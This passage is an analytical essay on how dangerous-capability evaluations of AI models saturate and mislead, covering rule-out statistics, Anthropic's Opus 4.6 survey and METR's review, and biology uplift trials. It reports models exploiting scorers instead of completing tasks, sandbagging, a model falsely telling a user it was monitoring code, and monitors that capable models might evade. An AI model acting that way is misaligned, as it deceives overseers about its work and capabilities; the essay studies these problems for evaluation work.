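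A perfect score is in one way easier to place than a middling one, because real models don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent that Murray and colleagues considered had solved the tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as having reached the 14th task. A model that solves every task needs no such approximation. It fits the first half of the experts' condition exactly, but the benchmark can't test the second half, that the model fails at anything harder.

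### What to put in the top row

In a table already in use, the safest entry for a perfect score is a lower bound, "at least 58%" instead of "58%". The analyst then has to assume only that extra capability doesn't reduce harm, and doesn't need to know how far models are past the ceiling. The bound is enough if the company or regulator must act at 50%, but if the limit is 70%, it can't show that the model is below it. Multiplying bounds, as SaferAI's risk models do, also makes them looser. If eight factors are each 10% above their bounds, their product is more than twice the product of the bounds.

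Organisers of a new elicitation could add an open-ended top level and ask about a model that solves every task and may be able to do more. This adds only one question and matches what a perfect score means. But each expert then has to estimate both how far the model's abilities exceed what the benchmark can measure and how much the excess helps criminals. The answer also holds only for the models the expert had in mind. It would help to name them in the question, for example "the strongest model on public sale in June 2027", though the organisers would have to ask again for later generations.

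Asking experts about levels beyond the hardest task keeps the two estimates separate. Experts could give probabilities of harm for models that solve tasks two, four or sixteen times as long. The analyst could then decide how likely a new model is to be at each level and use those likelihoods as weights to average the experts' probabilities. SaferAI's software could already do this averaging. Murray and colleagues describe spreading probability over several score levels when a model's capability is uncertain, and their method would only need more levels above the benchmark's ceiling. When stronger models arrive, the analyst can change the weights without consulting the experts again. The weights are still an assumption, since no result on the old benchmark can support them. The experts would also be judging tasks that nobody has written, at levels where their estimates are likely to be least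 certain.

Some of those harder tasks already exist for Cybench. The pilot left out a task that took the fastest human team 24 hours, about two doublings of the time for *Frog WAF*. If a model solves it, and solve time is a fair measure of difficulty, the model's ability extends at least that far beyond *Frog WAF*. Anthropic's runs skipped some tasks, so an analyst would first have to check that they included this one.

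An easier alternative is to extend the existing curve, which Murray and colleagues mention as a possible use of the finished mapping. This is risky because the pilot's estimates don't rise at a steady rate. At the average slope over the whole table, a model two doublings beyond *Frog WAF* would give the criminals a 69% chance. But the estimates rose by ten points between the last two tasks, which are less than half a doubling apart. At that slope, the chance would reach 100% before the second doubling. The analyst has to assume that one of these slopes continues, and the experts' answers don't show which.

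Evidence from outside the benchmark could replace some of these assumptions. Harder tests and transcripts of a model's attempts may show how far past the ceiling it is, provided the analyst can relate them to the capability scale the experts used. Analysts could also check the harm estimates against crime figures. In one of SaferAI's ransomware models, the number of attacks per group is predicted to rise enough for security companies to notice once AI saturates BountyBench. Murray and colleagues warn that AI capability and attack figures are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of capability. Attacks could rise because models are far past the ceiling, or because more criminals have started using models that have barely reached it.

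## Why does passing a rule-out evaluation tell so little?

At best, a perfect Cybench score sets a minimum for the harm probability. Developers also use tests called rule-out evaluations to set a maximum. They give a model tasks that any dangerous model should be able to solve, and if it fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability. A model passes by solving the tasks, so a pass is the unwelcome result, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe or dangerous.

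Anthropic built one of its internal test suites this way, using scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. It reasoned that a model unable to do most of them couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, and it set the threshold at 0.6. A score below that would rule the capability out, while a higher score would only mean that the model needed a closer look.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how these evaluations generally work. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one or consists of its easier parts, gets the best performance it can out of the model, and extrapolates to real use. When the proxy consists of easier parts, failure is stronger evidence than success. A model that can't exploit a single known flaw almost certainly can't carry out a whole attack, but many models that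 can exploit the flaw will fail at the rest of the attack.

A rule-in evaluation, by contrast, uses tasks so hard, or so close to the real harm, that passing is good evidence that a model is dangerous, though a dangerous model may well fail.

### How far a result moves the probability

The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. For a pass, it is

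P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | harmless).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose an analyst thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (odds of 1 to 9) and that 98% of dangerous models would pass. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a dangerous model is 19.6 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. A pass then raises the odds to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%, and a fail lowers the probability to 0.2%. But if harmless models improve until 90% of them pass, a dangerous model is 1.09 times as likely to pass as a harmless one, and a pass raises the probability from 10% to only 11%.

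| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out, when new | 98% | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Rule-out, when most models pass | 98% | 90% | 11% | 2.2% |
| Rule-in | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

The tasks are the same in the first two rows. The test lost its value because harmless models got better at those tasks, and the test's designers can't prevent that. Even a fail is weaker evidence than before, though by then few models fail.

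When a pass hardly changes the odds, the analyst's final estimate depends almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. For example, someone who started at 40% ends at 42%. Two people who disagree about a model will disagree about as much after seeing the result.

The rates in the table are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Nobody has a collection of dangerous models to test, so analysts have to base the 98% on their judgment of the tasks. The pass rate of harmless models is easier to estimate, because analysts can look at earlier models that passed and then caused no trouble. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had scored 0.604 on the suite with the limit of 0.6, so a pass by its successor could not be very alarming.

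A score-to-harm table based on a rule-out evaluation would go out of date for the same reason. If experts filled it in when few harmless models could pass, the harm probability listed for a pass would be far too high once most harmless models could pass.

### What a run of failures can establish

A rule-out evaluation is reassuring only if the model really can't do the tasks, and a few failed attempts don't establish that. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) uses a one-sided statistical test to assess the claim that a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a success rate *p*₀ that would be unacceptable, observes *k* successes in *n* independent attempts, and asks whether the true rate could still be *p*₀ or higher.

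In the simplest case, every attempt fails. If the true success rate were *p*₀, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. To exclude *p*₀ at the usual 5% level, this chance must be 0.05 or less, which requires roughly 3/*p*₀ attempts. Excluding a 10% success rate takes 29 failures in a row, and excluding a 1% rate takes 299. If one attempt succeeds, excluding a 1% rate takes 473 attempts in total.

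Anthropic made 30 attempts at each of its autonomy evaluations for Opus 4.6. Even if all 30 failed, that would rule out only success rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 9% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing 30 times in a row, yet someone who tried ten times would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this matters depends on the harm, but a criminal can often try again easily and needs to succeed only once.

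A test with fewer than 299 attempts cannot exclude a 1% success rate, even if the model fails every time. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited findings that models lacked a capability were underpowered for the policy claims based on them. They also show that sequential testing, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough, takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. Testing many capabilities at once requires more attempts. If an evaluator tests ten capabilities at the 5% level and the model's true success rate on each is exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% among the ten tests, so each needs 528 failures instead of 299 to exclude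 a 1% rate.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction for clustered samples treats these 300 failures as about 19 independent ones, which rule out only success rates above roughly 14%. If all 300 had been independent, they would have ruled out rates above 1%.

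The number of tests a model passes can also mislead. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests of stealth were less independent than you would expect from their number, and that its tests of whether the model understood its own situation were narrow. They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

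More attempts don't help with sandbagging, because the formula describes how often the model succeeds in the test, not how often it could succeed if it tried. A model can also score below its ability because its tools are poor. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make low-level machine-learning code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold, so the model missed the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold but passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

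*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that test results show only the least a model can do. Redwood Research is more hopeful, and treats an upper bound on capability as achievable if the developer can defend its assumptions about getting the model's best performance. Under both views, rule-out evaluations can still be useful for models that fail by a wide margin, because a better scaffold might double a model's score but is unlikely to enable a model that can barely write a program to do research.

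### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If Anthropic had concluded that it could, the company's safety policy at the time would have required a documented case that it had identified the risks from a model with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

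Anthropic said that most of its automated autonomy evaluations were saturated and no longer useful for ruling the capability out. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks in one internal suite and scored 0.61 on the other, just above the limit of 0.6. The model did miss one target, solving an average of 21 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified when the target was more than half. Anthropic didn't rely on this result to rule the capability out, and it would have been weak evidence, since some of that benchmark's checks reject working solutions.

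Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

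Anthropic trusted its staff over its tests because it thought that observing a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. It also thought the job requires much more than the short tasks the model had mastered. Staff surveyed said Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the work but lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. The survey deliberately included people in other roles, whereas earlier ones had focused on the heaviest users. Anthropic also admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

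Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It stated that none of the survey's participants believed the model met the threshold.

### What the reviewers objected to

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

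METR's most serious criticism of the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so the risk could be large even if everyone chose that answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording may have biased answers towards low estimates. The title and opening line showed that Anthropic would use the survey to decide on the threshold, and the table with the key question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could make the result look safer even if nobody felt pressured. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to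 think the pressure was strong. Its own trials with software developers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

In the original version of its review, summarised on its website in May, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from its updated review. In the accurate count, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

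METR classed the small sample as a minor issue, but it limits what the survey could show even if every answer were clear. If 15 randomly chosen staff all say no, up to 18% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the same formula as for failed attempts. This sample wasn't random, and the share of staff who say yes isn't the probability that the model is over the threshold. To estimate that probability from the survey, an analyst would need to know how staff would answer about a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected "many" to say yes in that case, but had not fixed a number in advance.

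For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had set a rule that the model would count as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most estimated the speedup from using it at less than threefold. This rule is too weak to offer much reassurance. If a quarter of the people who use a model every day think it could replace a junior colleague, it quite possibly can, yet it could still count as below the threshold. Staff who have used a new model for only a few days are also poorly placed to judge what it could do with better tools.

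METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it. It also pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for instance if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

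In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written when the model came out, Zvi Mowshowitz said that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its way of deciding was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for Opus 5. He and METR both worried that, although the conclusion was probably correct, the procedure might have produced the same conclusion about a model over the threshold.

### What Anthropic has relied on since

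By April, Anthropic was using a different threshold. To meet it, a model had to be able either to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The first condition is much harder to meet than replacing an entry-level researcher, while the second covers METR's case of rapid progress without full automation.

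The system card for Claude Mythos Preview explains how the overall pace at which Anthropic's models improve, a measure the company was already tracking in February, could help rule the threshold out. Anthropic reasoned that AI can't be speeding up progress if progress isn't speeding up, but that any speedup has to be investigated because more staff or computing power could also cause it. In February, Anthropic had estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year. Mythos Preview then improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, so the measure alone could no longer rule out acceleration by AI. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with moderately less confidence than before, that the model was below the threshold. That conclusion may well be right, but it again depends on the company's judgment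 of its own work.

For Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic ran no new survey and stopped reporting the old research tasks. It argued mainly that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. This is a sound way to clear a weaker model, but any error in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one.

Anthropic added five examples of mistakes from about 5,600 sessions of internal use. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring some code changes when it was not. The examples show real weaknesses, but a few failures are weak evidence of inability for the same reason that a pass is weak evidence of danger. A model able to do most of a researcher's work would probably also produce five bad sessions in 5,600. The rate of such failures would be more informative. Anthropic noted that the examples bear only on whether the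 model could replace its researchers, since a model with serious weaknesses might still greatly speed up research.

Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5 in July on the grounds that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. According to a summary of Anthropic's August risk report carried by the trading platform Webull, Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, and it raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low".

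In September, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 by combining reports of the model's shortcomings, internal measures of how much it speeds up research, the trend in capabilities and outside testing by METR. This is better than a single survey because the sources can fail for different reasons. But none of them yet has a limit as clear as the old 0.6, so outsiders have a harder time telling what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

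The same system card shows another way to report a saturated test. A version of the model without its usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The likelihood ratio supports this reading because most models could pass such a test. An inconclusive result also leaves the decision about safeguards open.

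### Treating the model as dangerous

A developer that can't rule out a capability can act as if the model had it. Anthropic did this in February by writing the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required for a model above the threshold. It takes the same approach to known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say confidently whether Opus 4.8 could significantly help people with basic technical training, so it added filters that check requests as they arrive, restricted who could be exempted, and paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. With such protections in place, it matters less whether the model is over the threshold.

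Precautions burden legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless requests. If a model that passes the evaluation still has an 11% chance of being dangerous, precautions will be unnecessary about eight times out of nine. They are still worth taking if the harm they would prevent is more than about nine times the burden they impose. That is easy to believe for a biological weapon, but less obvious for ordinary computer crime.

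The stronger objection is that a precaution works only if suitable safeguards exist. A report on sabotage may reveal problems, but it does not make a model less capable of sabotage. In February, Anthropic expected that a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need much stronger safeguards, but it had not yet worked out what they should be.

### Building tests that would be alarming to pass

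Another response is to build rule-in evaluations. In biology, developers have tended to use progressively harder tests, from factual questions to finding errors in laboratory instructions to coaching a beginner. Each time models passed, sceptics could reply that making a weapon takes more than that. Evaluators could instead start from a test that would persuade almost everyone that a model is dangerous, and work backwards. They might give people without training $50,000, a simple laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus, with AI help for half of them chosen at random. For AI research, they could use projects that take a junior researcher a week or two. Developers and regulators would agree in advance on which results warrant action.

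Such tests are expensive and slow, and some carry risks of their own. Agreeing on a limit is also difficult, since some people would be alarmed if 5% of the beginners succeeded and others only if 50% did. If the group without AI did just as well, the worry would be that beginners can succeed without the model, and restricting it would not help much.

Harder tests can saturate too. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* pointed out that Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%. If a test takes a year to run, several newer models may come out before it finishes.

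The best objection, though, is that a rule-in evaluation gives little warning. In the example above, a dangerous model fails it 60% of the time, and a fail only lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 6%. By the time a model passes, it is probably already dangerous. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of testing programmes, therefore recommends dividing the money between tests of the most severe capabilities and tests close to what current models can do. The tests close to current capabilities keep the estimate of progress up to date, and the tests of severe capabilities limit how long a developer can take to notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

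### Arguing from safeguards instead of inability

A developer can also stop claiming that its model is incapable of causing harm and argue instead that its safeguards would prevent it. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how to structure an argument that an AI system is safe, predicted that developers would need to do this. It rates arguments from inability as strong when a model is far from having dangerous capabilities, as with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could hardly have caused a catastrophe. But it expects them to fail for advanced models, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities.

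*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument about scheming in this way. It lists the known objections and finds that many would defeat a case that rested on inability alone. They matter less when the case relies mostly on monitoring and other controls, and the paper concludes that there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

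Relying on controls takes a lot of work because the developer has to build them, run them continuously and test them against a capable opponent, which may be the model itself. It also still depends on claims about what the model can't do. Monitoring protects people only if the model can't evade it, which developers check by testing. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage relied partly on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's checks for dangerous goals. In the same report, Anthropic warned that more capable models might get around such checks more easily. A test of evasion is a rule-out evaluation like the others, and it will stop being reassuring when models begin to pass it.

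## When do rising scores stop tracking the dangerous skill?

A score-to-harm table can be wrong long before any model reaches the benchmark's maximum score, because models may gain points without becoming more dangerous, or become more dangerous in ways that earn no points.

### A score in two parts

Suppose a model's score *s* is the sum of two parts:

*s* = *d* + *t*

The model earns *d* points through the dangerous skill and *t* points through anything that helps only on the test, such as having seen the questions. Experts filling in a table can't observe the two parts, but they have some idea of the usual mix. As long as the mix stays the same, they can allow for the test-specific points, so those points don't distort their probability estimates. Group B in the Cybench pilot did something like this when it gave low probabilities even for models that solve hard puzzles.

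The table goes wrong when the mix changes. Write *u* for dangerous ability that the test doesn't cover, measured in the same points. For small changes,

error of the table ≈ slope × (growth in *t* − growth in *u*)

where the slope is the rise in harm probability per point, and growth is measured from what the experts assumed. If the error is positive, the table overstates the harm.

Suppose the harm probability is 30% at a score of 40 and rises by half a percentage point with each further point. A new model scores 60, so the table gives 40%. If only 5 of the 20 extra points come from improvement in the dangerous skill, the correct figure is 32.5%. If all 20 do, and the model has also gained untested dangerous abilities equivalent to another 10 points, the correct figure is 45%. Both errors can occur at once and partly cancel, so an analyst may notice neither.

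Inflated scores cause larger errors in tables where the probability of harm rises steeply with the score. If practice on puzzles lets a model solve tasks twice as long without making it better at crime, Group A's figure in the pilot will be about 8 percentage points too high and Group B's about 2.

### Gaining points without the skill

The simplest way to raise a score without gaining the skill is to use leaked test items. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested biology novices with and without AI on eight sets of written and computer-based problems. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find few questions, and asked people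 not to look at the answers. Novices with AI beat the models working alone most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. The researchers credit the back-and-forth between person and model, but leaked answers may have helped. Leaked answers can also raise a model's own score if its training data included those pages.

Training on similar tasks is harder to spot because nothing has leaked and some of the gain is real. A model that practises hacking puzzles probably gets better at some kinds of hacking. Such training may explain some of the highest CyberGym scores, as depthfirst suspected. In November 2026, critics similarly suspected that OpenAI's chart of falling perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might have exaggerated recent models' general progress. OpenAI had measured perplexity on code, and recent models train more heavily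 on code. Ivanov checked this on 19 models whose weights anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Measuring perplexity on web text, code or miscellaneous data made little difference to the results, so the suspicion was probably wrong for those models.

Models can also exploit the scorer. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report on frontier models that exploited the evaluation software, or test cases they could see, instead of completing the task. They caution that these examples come from particular tasks and don't show how often models cheat. Points gained this way clearly belong to *t* in a biology test, but less clearly in a hacking benchmark, because breaking into the scoring software is itself a kind of hacking. An analyst who deletes such runs from a hacking benchmark may be discarding evidence of danger.

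Finally, a test's format can leave out the hard part of the real task. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents real laboratory records up to the point where scientists had to choose their next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A test of interpretation alone would have made the agents look much more useful. The figures are rough because there were only 20 tasks, with one run on each.

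OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. Working scientists seem to notice the difference. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

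### Danger that earns no points

The reverse error occurs when a model gains an ability the test doesn't measure. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, which lets more people use specialised design tools. Experts can use agents to test far more designs than before. A model could gain these abilities without getting better at answering multiple-choice questions about viruses.

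LabBench may understate the danger from some users. Reilly and colleagues used one-sentence hints to show that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use. An experienced biologist could supply such hints, so the model may be more useful to that person than its score indicates.

People also get better at using a model after its developer has published its scores. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices had room to improve without a new model. One of the organisers of a large laboratory trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The harm probability for a given model can rise throughout that time while its score stays the same.

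### Written tests and laboratory work

The best evidence on how far test scores diverge from practice comes from biology. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on written problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

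*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to the laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from the same three companies and ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

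Participants attempted five tasks. Three were the core steps in producing a virus from a genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

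| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology (computer-based) | 53.4% | 58.2% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.2 |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The first three rows show average scores from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two show success rates from Hong and colleagues' trial. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differ, but the two studies used many of the same models. On the written virology test, novices with AI also beat human experts, who averaged 22.2% using the internet but no AI. According to METR, o3 alone had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions. In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks,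 compared with five of the 76 without.

Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help. Score-to-harm tables rely on the same kind of judgment, so there is reason to doubt them where nobody has compared their estimates with a trial.

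AI did seem to help a little. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pass-or-fail results didn't show most of this progress.

### Objections to the trial

The trial was too small given how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help.

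Hong and colleagues' estimates are better evidence against a very large effect, since they make a fivefold increase unlikely for these models and participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing such studies around the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. But a smaller increase could still matter if many people attempted the same crime.

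Another objection is that the participants used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can help more with a failed experiment when given a photo of it. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching them.

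Many commentators concluded that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by doing laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue that wrong advice from the models was also to blame. Their team of researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts from the DNA-assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct, which shows that lenient scoring can inflate results even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

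Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what people used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had the wrong fragments and four more had the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if we assume all 56 started with a workable plan. The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with the wrong fragments might have failed anyway.

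This dispute matters for estimating harm from written biology scores. If the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, better written answers will not help novices much, and a table based on those scores will keep overstating the harm. If the main obstacle was bad advice, the gap between written and practical results could close as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and gave better answers to poorly written questions, so they expect that future trials could find more uplift.

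The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who are better able to recognise a wrong answer. In its post, METR calls for trials with expert teams but warns that they will be much harder to run. The novices did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could complete a whole project alone.

Other trials do little to settle these questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025, one with eight people that found no evidence of uplift and one with ten whose results tended to favour AI use. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a virus, using either its Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of ten Beam users and eight of ten Kimi users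 scored zero. The study can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. One Beam user in ten scored above zero, but with so few users the true rate could be almost 40%, and written plans can't show whether anyone could carry them out.

### How to detect a break

Analysts can check for memorisation by giving models new questions of the same difficulty. If scores fall, the old scores were probably inflated. Ivanov used only text written after every model's training data ended, so memorised passages could not explain the results. LabBench's questions were also new, but its creators reworked any task that a model solved too easily, so its low scores can't show that models had memorised older biology tests. Even well-matched questions would not reveal a flaw in the format. The 2025 models would probably have scored high again on a new set of written virology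 questions, and those scores would not have shown how little the models helped in the laboratory.

Filters remove questions that a model may have memorised or could look up. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined possible contamination in three groups of benchmarks and published a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam. Filters work best on exact copies and can miss paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues learned that their questions had leaked only because participants came across them. Ending data collection early limited how much the leak helped human participants but did nothing about copies that the models might have read in training.

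A gap between scores on related benchmarks can show what those scores depend on. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on Long-Form Virology, where they gave every novice the key paper. They suspect that AI helps less when people don't have to find the literature themselves. This result is uncertain because they accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

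Their molecular biology test gave a more useful warning, since it was the only one of four tests with an expert comparison on which novices with AI still did worse than experts. The novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. In the laboratory trial, AI users then struggled with DNA assembly, which is also part of molecular biology. But the best model working alone scored 49.2% on the written test, well above the experts, so a developer looking only at model scores would have missed the warning. Comparing benchmarks also won't reveal a problem that they all leave out. METR observes in its post that scores in different areas of biology tend to rise together, so agreement among written tests is weak evidence about laboratory work.

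Measuring outcomes is the most direct check, but the results arrive late. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR's post. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so money was not the main obstacle. The post suggests that skilled organisers are harder to find, and proposes trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark results still mean what people think.

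Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = *β*₁ × score 1 + *β*₂ × score 2 + …

The *β*s show how much uplift has accompanied each point on each benchmark. Developers could then run new trials only for spot checks and for models with a worrying prediction. However, few large trials have been run so far, which limits how well the *β*s can be estimated. The prediction would also be wrong if developers began to gain points in new ways, as would a score-to-harm table.

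Trial results can also replace benchmark scores when experts estimate the probability of harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Experts making such an estimate don't have to guess how written answers translate into laboratory success, but they still have to guess how that success translates into attacks.

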